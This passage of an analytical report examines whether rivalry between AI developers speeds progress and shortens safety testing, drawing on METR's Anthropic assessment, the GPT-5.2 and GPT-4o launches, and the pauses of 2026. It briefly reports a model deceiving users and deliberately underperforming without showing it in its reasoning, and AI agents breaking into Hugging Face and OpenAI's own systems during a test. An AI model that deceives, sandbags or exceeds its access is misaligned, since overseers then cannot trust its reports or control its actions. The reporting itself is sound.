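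Falling costs can also give a developer with no rivals a reason to wait. Suppose it could train a model for $1 billion today or $300 million next year. It would train the model today only if an extra year of sales were worth more than the $700 million saved by waiting. Rapid progress therefore makes AI attractive to invest in, but it doesn't always lead a monopolist to develop it sooner.

### Research that AI speeds up

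AI models now also help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes at one developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

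METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

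If the earlier pace is 1, the present pace is 1.9, with AI's help contributing about 0.7 and other changes about 0.2. The original 1.0 is still more than half of the total, and METR's estimate doesn't explain what caused it. The estimate shows that research has become more productive, which raises technical opportunity, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would work without rivals.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain, as other ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

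Catching up could be a third explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best model roughly matched OpenAI's in February 2024, trailed by three points in September 2025 and led in June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between the first two dates and 22 between the last two, 1.7 times as fast. Part of that increase may reflect the kind of catching up that Lerner found among disk-drive makers, rather than faster progress at the frontier.

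Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently cares how fast its rivals move, but that doesn't show that rivals affect its own speed. In early November, Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, basing that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

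The acceleration continued while Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that his September 12 essay appeared during METR's assessment. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way. But Anthropic could also have sped up without deciding to, because its researchers had better tools.

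### Where the trends bend

The biggest increase in rivalry and the biggest advance in technique came at different times. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 set off a rush of competing products, while OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The trends should steepen soon after ChatGPT's launch if rivalry sets the pace, allowing some time to buy chips and train models, or around the release of the reasoning models if technique does.

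The table shows how Epoch AI's measures changed. On the capability index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scores 150.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier language models | 5-fold a year | 5-fold a year | No change reported since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold in 2023 | 2.5-fold a year | Around the start of 2024 |
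| Capability, fitted as one line with a bend | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
| Capability, with separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |

Investment jumped soon after ChatGPT's release. Chip sales surged in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by five big technology companies has grown 70 percent a year since March 2023. Fear of competitors would explain this, but ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted such a product. Nvidia's H100 chip, which led the surge in sales, was another development that affected all the companies at once.

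Training runs show no matching jump. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for them since 2020, covering the years before and after ChatGPT's release. That rate can hide a temporary change, but training runs were already growing quickly before the rush began.

Capability trends are harder to interpret. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025, and the bend fit best at April 8, 2024. The 90 percent confidence interval, March 2023 to August 2024, excludes both ChatGPT's launch and the release of the first reasoning models.

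Taken at face value, this date supports rivalry as the explanation. Developers responding to ChatGPT could easily have needed 17 months to buy chips and train better models. Reasoning models can't have caused the rise in the best scores, because the first one was released five months later.

But Epoch AI's method requires the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, so it can misdate a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models. Extended backward, the two lines cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. So a bend in the spring of 2024 is consistent with a real change in September.

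Other results also point to a change in September. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, and separate lines for the two kinds of model did best on three of four capability measures. An analysis of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, dates the change to October 2024.

The three measures on which progress accelerated concentrate on math and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working code in five attempts without outside tools. More chips or longer working hours would probably have helped with all four, so the difference suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning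 models, which may be too little to show a change.

AI progress has almost certainly sped up since 2023, at least in math and programming. The date and cause are less certain. The line with a bend was fitted to only 17 record-setting models, and several smooth curves fit nearly as well, so there may have been no sudden break. Little of the data comes from before ChatGPT, so a change in late 2022 would be hard to detect.

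ChatGPT probably changed how much companies invested, while reasoning models changed how fast capability grew. The effect of reasoning models supports the opportunity explanation, but it doesn't explain why developers worked on them when they did. OpenAI may have wanted to stay ahead of Google, or it may just have had a promising idea.

### What high returns leave unexplained

High returns explain why developers invest in AI better than they explain why developers do less safety work, since a developer expecting a more valuable release could afford more testers. Without rivals, higher returns would reduce testing only if they made developers lose more by waiting.

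Fast technical progress can shorten testing even when a developer has no rival. Suppose a model earns money until its developer's next one replaces it on a fixed date. Each week of testing costs about 1 percent of the model's sales if that date is two years away, and about 4 percent if it is six months away. With a τ of four weeks, the best testing time falls from 13 weeks to eight. But a developer with no rivals could postpone the next model, and its subscribers would keep paying for the old one. Delay therefore probably costs it less than calculated here, and fast progress alone would probably shorten its testing by less than five weeks.

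An investment may be profitable partly because it takes customers from rivals, so profit alone doesn't show a technical opportunity. Suppose a $10 billion data center would bring in $15 billion, with $9 billion from new uses of AI and $6 billion from customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor. A monopolist would already have those customers, so it would gain only $9 billion, less than the cost, and wouldn't build. Revenue growing as fast as spending therefore doesn't show whether technical opportunity explains the investment, unless someone separates new sales from sales taken from rivals.

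Competition also leads companies to fund some of the research that reveals the technical returns. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI noted that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier models within a year, which put companies under pressure to keep improving. Without that pressure, they might have discovered reasoning models later. The size of this effect is unknown, and the simulation of Intel without AMD suggests that competition doesn't always speed up progress.

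Counting those discoveries as technical opportunity makes sense when predicting what would happen if a developer's rivals disappeared tomorrow, but not when estimating how far AI would have advanced by now if there had never been any rivals.

AI that speeds up research makes competition and technical opportunity even harder to separate as causes, because it raises both the return to research and the value of a lead. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival when it builds a tool that doubles the speed of its research, and the rival builds the same tool three months later. By then the leader has done research that would have taken six months at the old pace. It is still three months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in capability has doubled.

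The gap would keep growing if each improvement sped up the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. In the testing-time model, a developer that expected this would lose more from delay, because its own next model would arrive sooner, and more from being pre-empted, because coming second would be worse. Both would give it reason to cut its tests, and an observer couldn't tell from the speed of its progress which mattered more.

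## Release dates and safety testing around rival launches

A developer's response to a rival's launch is more direct evidence of whether it is racing than the overall speed of progress, because the launch changes the competition on a known date. If a developer planned six weeks of safety tests but ran only four after a competitor launched a better model, it may have been racing. An early launch alone doesn't show that a developer skipped tests, because it could instead have dropped features, added testers or left less time between the last test and the release.

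### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3, a strong competitor. Reporters learned a good deal about what OpenAI did in between.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 12 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| November 25 | At least one outside tester has GPT-5.2 |
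| December 1 | Sam Altman declares a "code red" in a memo to staff |
| December 9 | Launch date for GPT-5.2 that The Verge reported in advance |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

Gemini 3 beat its competitors on several benchmarks, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 soon did well too. Altman responded with a "code red", moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI had been counting on some of the delayed projects for revenue, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (2025). The company planned for the code red to last eight weeks and had declared earlier ones over DeepSeek and Claude.

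This is good evidence that rivals changed OpenAI's plans. Technical opportunity alone doesn't easily explain why a company would put off sources of revenue two weeks after a competitor's launch. But moving engineers from advertising to ChatGPT doesn't necessarily affect safety testing, and we can't tell from it when OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-5.2.

### Did rivals change the launch date?

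Tom Warren of The Verge reported in early December that pressure from competitors had led OpenAI to move the launch of GPT-5.2 from later that month to December 9. His article, reposted by techyes, doesn't name its sources, but the date was off by only two days. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) added in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (reposted by Low, 2025), that some employees had asked for a delay to improve the model, but executives overruled them.

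OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). The article reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, also denied rushing the model. Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reports that Simo said the company had been building it "for many months". She said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week.

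Simo's statement about the months of work is compatible with Warren's report, because a company can spend nine months on a model and still launch it two weeks early after a rival overtakes it. Her statement about the code red may also be true even if Gemini 3 did affect the date. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman's memo already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, so OpenAI could have chosen the new date in the 13 days between Google's launch and the memo. Only the executives' broader denial contradicts Warren's report.

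OpenAI also said that customers had been trying the model for "several weeks", which, as Kahn points out, means it existed before the code red. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, notes that the tester Matt Shumer reported access from November 25, and infers that the release wasn't especially rushed. But November 25 was a week after Gemini 3 came out, and OpenAI would have needed a working version in November to move a late-December launch up to December 11.

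Competition probably brought the launch forward, since Warren's date was close and the Journal's account fits his well. But even if OpenAI had planned to launch on December 31, it moved the date by only 20 days. Warren also wrote that OpenAI's launch dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements.

The short gap between the two launches adds little to this evidence. The counts at the start of this report include 28 major releases by Anthropic, Google and Meta between early 2023 and mid-2026, about one every six and a half weeks. If those releases came at random times, an OpenAI launch on an arbitrary date would have about a 40 percent chance of following one of them within 23 days.

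### Did OpenAI cut its safety tests?

Neither Warren nor the Journal reported that OpenAI dropped a safety test. The employees who favored a delay wanted to improve the model, which could have meant fewer mistakes in spreadsheets. Mowshowitz remarks that the episode could have been a reckless push, or three of 25 employees wanting more time. He saw no sign of recklessness, but he doubted that OpenAI could give each model proper attention if it released one every month.

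On launch day OpenAI published a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers forbidden requests, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, factual errors, deception, and dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. Two outside organizations contributed results, Irregular on hacking and Apollo Research on deception and sabotage. OpenAI must have finished the tests in the card by the launch.

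Most of the results were as good as GPT-5.1's or better. OpenAI had also tried the model on some ChatGPT users before the launch, and found that it deceived them in 1.6 percent of cases, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. Other results left unfinished business:

- GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker version, resisted one set of tricks less well than its predecessor. OpenAI blamed some of the failures on faulty grading, but part of the decline seemed real, and the company said it would investigate for future updates.
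- OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a hacking benchmark because it had trouble getting the others to work on its systems.

A developer might leave problems like these because it was in a hurry or because it considered them minor. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI would have fixed them with two more weeks, because it gives no dates or durations for the tests and doesn't list any that OpenAI planned and then dropped.

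Simo's claim that GPT-5.2 was safer on "pretty much every dimension" doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI tested it either. The system card supports her claim on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where scores rose. But those scores measure how the model behaved, while confidence in its safety depends on how thoroughly OpenAI looked for problems. A model can behave better than its predecessor even if its developer examined it less carefully.

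On April 24, 2026, OpenAI updated the card with tests of GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. People or other AI models can read this text to look for misbehavior. In these tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning was somewhat less revealing than GPT-5's. In some cases the model appeared to underperform on purpose without any sign of this in its reasoning. Users had the model for more than four months before OpenAI published this weakness. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests in December, because the methods may not have been ready; one comes from a paper dated 2026.

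Later disputes about OpenAI's testing concern other models. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company replied that the model had completed its full testing process, according to Fortune (2026). The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental models that attacked another company's computers. For GPT-5.2, the evidence suggests that rivals changed the release date by days or weeks, but their effect on safety testing is unknown.

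### Earlier reports of shortened testing

The evidence of hurried testing is much better for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A Washington Post investigation from that July, reprinted by the Sun Journal, found that testers squeezed a new set of evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

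A member of the testing team told the Post that one week was enough, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed". He said the team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time in the future.

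The Post's article shows that a deadline compressed the tests, but the claim that a rival caused the deadline comes from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). PPC Land reports the further allegations that Altman chose May 13, the day before a Google launch, and cut months of planned testing to seven days. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar accusation, so the matter was still in dispute two years after the launch.

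The change can't have been very sudden, because the testing team knew in April that time would be short and began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch. Altman could still have moved the date earlier in the spring. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is less helpful than GPT-5.2's because it is dated August 8, almost three months after the launch, so its publication doesn't show which tests OpenAI had finished by May.

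In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had been tested for six months. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

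Automation could explain part of the change. In the testing-time model, assurance depends on testing time divided by τ, the slowness of the tests, so automation could explain the whole drop from 26 weeks to one, with no loss of assurance, only if it made the tests 26 times as fast. That may be realistic when a computer can ask the questions and grade the answers, but not when biologists have to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. The comparison may also be unfair, because six months could be the length of GPT-4's whole testing program, while "days" could be the time one group had with a newer model.

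A missing safety test would be stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a shorter one, because automation can explain why a test takes less time but not why a developer doesn't run it. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models, or train them further on specialized data, to see how dangerous they could become if someone set out to misuse them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such tests and that it documents its methods openly. Cost could also explain a missing test, since these tests need custom data and outside experts, and even a developer with no rivals might want to save the money.

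The newspaper's sources also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. If so, testing a checkpoint saves time without losing much assurance. But the test would miss any dangerous ability added in the last stage of training.

### Other reasons for early launches and short tests

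A rival's launch also shows what is technically possible, as o1's launch did for DeepSeek. Google said that Gemini 3's improvement came partly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kahn and colleagues explain that this surprised many people in the industry, who thought pretraining could bring little further improvement. OpenAI could hardly have pretrained a new model in the 23 days between the two launches, so this lesson doesn't explain GPT-5.2's launch date. But a developer can act within days on a simpler lesson, such as that customers want longer answers. In those cases, timing is less help in telling whether the developer was learning from its rival or afraid of it.

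Conferences can produce clusters of launches, just as new chips can. Google holds a conference for software developers every May, and other companies may want to make announcements while customers and reporters are paying attention. A company is racing if it launches the day before Google to draw publicity away from it, but not if it chooses that week because its customers have traveled to California.

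Release dates can also change because a government intervenes or a model fails a test. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. Someone comparing planned and actual release dates could easily mistake a delay like this for the company's own decision to be more careful.

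Shorter testing may also be appropriate for an update. OpenAI described GPT-5.2's safeguards as "largely the same" as those of earlier GPT-5 models, and its hacking and AI-research abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an already released OpenAI programming model, so six months of testing would have made less sense for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4. But small updates can bring large changes. A week after GPT-5.2, the company released a version for programmers, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes its cybersecurity abilities as "significantly stronger".

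Averaging testing times across updates and major models could make developers look less careful than they are. Suppose a developer tests major models for eight weeks and updates for three. Normally half of its releases are updates, so testing averages 5.5 weeks. After a rival's launch, it releases whatever it has ready, and four out of five releases are updates. Average testing falls to four weeks, although no model received less testing than usual for its type.

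A developer can also react before a rival launches. According to the lawsuits, OpenAI heard about Google's plans and launched GPT-4o a day before Google's launch. A study of only the weeks after each rival launch would count GPT-4o as released without pressure. Such a study should start measuring when a developer learns of the rival's plans, which may be when its executives hear a rumor.

### How to design a better study

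A sound study would begin with what each developer planned before it heard about the rival launch. For every release, researchers would record the planned launch date, the planned tests and how long each test was expected to take. They would then record what happened, including which tests the developer dropped and the reason it gave at the time. The reason matters because staff may drop a test for lack of time or because every model now passes it.

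The researchers would also compare close and distant rivals. If Google launches a programming tool, it competes closely with OpenAI's programming tool but only distantly with OpenAI's video generator. Both OpenAI products may benefit from the same improvements in testing, but only the programming tool is likely to lose customers.

Suppose developers plan six weeks of testing for every product, with these invented results:

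| Who has just launched | Planned testing | Actual testing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close rival | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | −2 weeks |
| A distant rival | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | −1 week |

Testing became a week shorter even for products that were unlikely to lose customers to a rival, perhaps because of better tools. If testing for the other products would also have become a week shorter without a close rival, rivalry accounts for the other week of their two-week reduction. Hill and Stein used the same kind of subtraction to separate the effect of competition from the effect of a protein's difficulty.

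The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Better tools might make this false, because a computer can more easily check whether a program runs than judge whether a video is harmful. If new tools saved two weeks on programming products and one week on video, they would explain the whole table without any effect from rivalry. If the programming products had instead become so capable that they needed seven weeks of testing, rivalry would have removed three weeks.

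The assumption could also fail because a close rival of one product can affect the developer's other products, as OpenAI's code red shows. If a developer moved engineers from its video generator to its programming tool, the video launch might slip, and the testers might use the delay to work for six weeks instead of five. The subtraction would then give an effect of two weeks on the programming tool, when the true effect is one. If the developer moved testers instead, testing of the video generator might suffer, and the subtraction would give too small an effect.

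Researchers can partly check the assumption by looking at periods without major launches. If testing times for programming and video products rose and fell together in those periods, they would probably have continued to do so without a launch. If testing times for programming products were already falling faster, researchers would need a different comparison.

A developer also learns more from close rivals than from distant ones, so the extra week may partly reflect this learning. The study could measure this by including research that a rival discloses without offering a product. Goldman recalls that Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google had no chatbot to sell until years later, so other developers learned from the paper without losing chatbot customers to Google.

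Suppose testing averages 4.5 weeks after a close rival discloses research of this kind. Learning would then explain the drop from five weeks to 4.5, and only the remaining half-week drop would count as racing. This might underestimate racing, because a research paper can also signal that a product is coming. The estimate is most reliable when the rival has no plans to sell anything, as with a university group.

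Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss steady competitive pressure, just as Cockburn and Henderson's study could. If developers plan six weeks of testing but would plan ten if they had no rivals, the subtraction would remove that four-week difference from the result.

The study would also need many releases. Suppose testing times typically differ from the plan by about two weeks for unrelated reasons. Researchers would then need about 63 releases in each group, or 126 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-week effect. The four largest American developers made only 39 major releases between early 2023 and mid-2026, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 1.8 weeks or more. Including smaller updates would help if researchers compared them only with other updates. Researchers would also have to measure assurance separately from time, for example with the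 planted faults described earlier.

### What existing records can and can't show

GovAI's list of 375 releases is large enough for such a study, but it was compiled to compare launches between regions. GovAI used public sources, which rarely give a company's original launch date or test plan.

Researchers could still use the list to test whether launches follow rivals' launches more often than chance would predict, but they would need care because it averages one release every eight days over eight years. If they counted every launch within two weeks of a competitor's as a response, nearly all launches would qualify.

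GovAI's findings also show that a model can have more than one launch date. In early 2026 several models, including Claude Mythos, went first to selected organizations. Measuring testing time up to that first release leaves out any testing done afterward, while measuring up to the wide release includes any time the developer spent waiting after testing ended. A study would need both dates and a record of the work done between them.

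Researchers could use system cards, which are available for many of these releases, to check whether developers report fewer tests when a close rival has just launched. But developers decide what to report, and they retire tests that have become too easy. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI says it used to report results on high-school, college and professional hacking challenges but now focuses on the professional ones. Someone counting tests would record this as a reduction in safety work, though the easier challenges probably added little assurance.

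The most valuable missing record is a dated test plan that a developer wrote before it knew about a rival's launch, along with every later change. For GPT-5.2, a plan from early November 2025 and its later changes would show whether OpenAI dropped or shortened any tests after Gemini 3 appeared. The history of planned launch dates matters less, because a launch can move without any loss of safety. Researchers would also need to know which version of the model was used in each test, so they could tell a short test of the final model from a long test of an earlier one.

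Outsiders can sometimes obtain such records. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and a similar arrangement could cover test plans. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may force OpenAI to produce schedules and emails from the spring of 2024. But people sue over products they believe caused harm, so court records would overrepresent cases where testing went badly. Developers could provide a fairer sample by giving every test plan to an outside organization before launch and letting it publish the plan afterward.

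Those plans would be especially informative when an expected rival launch doesn't happen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the model's October 2026 release after it failed safety tests. If Google or Anthropic had shortened its safety tests to keep up with that model, the cancellation gave it a chance to restore them. Restoring them would suggest that the company had been racing, unless news of OpenAI's failed tests had made it more cautious.

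## Written safety policies and the pauses of 2026

Developers rarely publish their plans for testing a particular model, but several publish general rules for handling dangerous models. Some of these rules cover what the developer will do if a rival is careless, careful or far behind, so they are the developer's own written reaction functions. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in 2026, so their rules can be compared with their conduct.

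### What the policies promise about rivals

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one required. It promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next danger level and the safeguards weren't ready.

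The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own requirements, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

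On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. It still promises to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it now lists many stricter safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

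In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. Under Appendix A, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research is plausibly a large part of the reason the pace of progress has doubled or soon will.

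OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. It contains an exception much like Anthropic's old one, but requires OpenAI to first confirm that the danger has really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

| Policy | If this happens | The developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches a danger level without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own requirements |
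| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | It delays until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival with a highly capable model can make such an argument | It delays until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
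| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |

Anthropic's 2026 policy does not promise a delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic can then go ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models already pose the same danger. If it does, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with theirs. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

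Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model if its rivals are far behind, but makes no such promise if a careless rival is close. Anthropic's own wording nearly fits the definition of racing, and the policy matches the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Anthropic may do more than it has promised, however, and writes in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It can also change the rules, as it did in April and July 2026, when it revised the definition of the automated-research threshold at which a model counts as "highly capable".

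### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Like Tan, Anthropic assumes the others would keep going. If Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the truth, a pause would be less self-defeating than Anthropic fears.

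Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it rewrote the policy because it expected a careless rival, before one had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. Weakening a promise for that reason still counts as racing, but the rewrite shows only how Anthropic expects to behave under pressure.

Some of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the new policy have less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a danger level. The US government had become less interested in AI safety, so Anthropic could no longer count on its help. And some safeguards might be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible".

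That last reason would matter even to a developer with no rivals. Suppose a policy required a safeguard that nobody could build for five years. A monopolist that kept its word would give up five years of sales from new models, and it might well rewrite the policy instead. So the decision to drop the promise isn't purely evidence of racing, even though Anthropic itself emphasizes rivals.

Williams and Freund argue that the old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a danger level, because reaching one could force it to pause. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but by then this no longer committed it to stopping. The announcement fits their argument, but METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which would have made a denial awkward under any policy.

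Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old rules, and if they were right, the rewrite changed Anthropic's promises more than its behavior.

### The slowdowns in date order

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Action | Stated reason |
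|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies | The model's hacking ability |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Slows development of a model called Astra until safeguards are ready | It can't rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reveals a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | An attack by its own AI agents, Astra's abilities and rapid research progress |
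| Late September | OpenAI | Cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests |
| November 10 | Anthropic | States that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Its rate of progress and expectations about future models |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announces a training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period | A higher standard of safety |

Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in the way it restricted Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). The same article, published two days after Anthropic's announcement, reports that OpenAI was finalizing a hacking-related product for a small set of partners. OpenAI must have started work on it before the announcement, so it probably wasn't just copying Anthropic. Models at both companies had become good at hacking at about the same time.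 A common shock like this can lead developers to become more careful at the same time, as well as to speed up.

A restricted release also sets a developer back less than a halt does. Anthropic's staff and the selected companies could keep using Mythos, while criminals could not. The restriction shows that Anthropic was willing to delay wider sales, but not that it was willing to fall behind in research.

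OpenAI's slowdown in August went further. In July, its AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems, and gradually restored that access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

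OpenAI had strong reasons to do this even during a race. The agents had also compromised parts of its own research systems, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, so carrying on as before would have put its own work at risk. OpenAI's framework also required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

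OpenAI therefore did roughly what its policy called for. Its August statement doesn't mention competitors, and OpenAI didn't use the exception that lets it relax its requirements in response to them. The exception may not have applied, since Anthropic had restricted its own most dangerous model. The episode shows that OpenAI followed a burdensome rule despite competition, but not what it would do if a rival released an equally dangerous model to everyone.

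OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a more direct example of a developer putting test results ahead of a launch date. But a model that deceives its users or ignores limits on its tasks may also be a poor product, so a developer with no concern for the public might have canceled it too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from that month to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making the models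 more capable.

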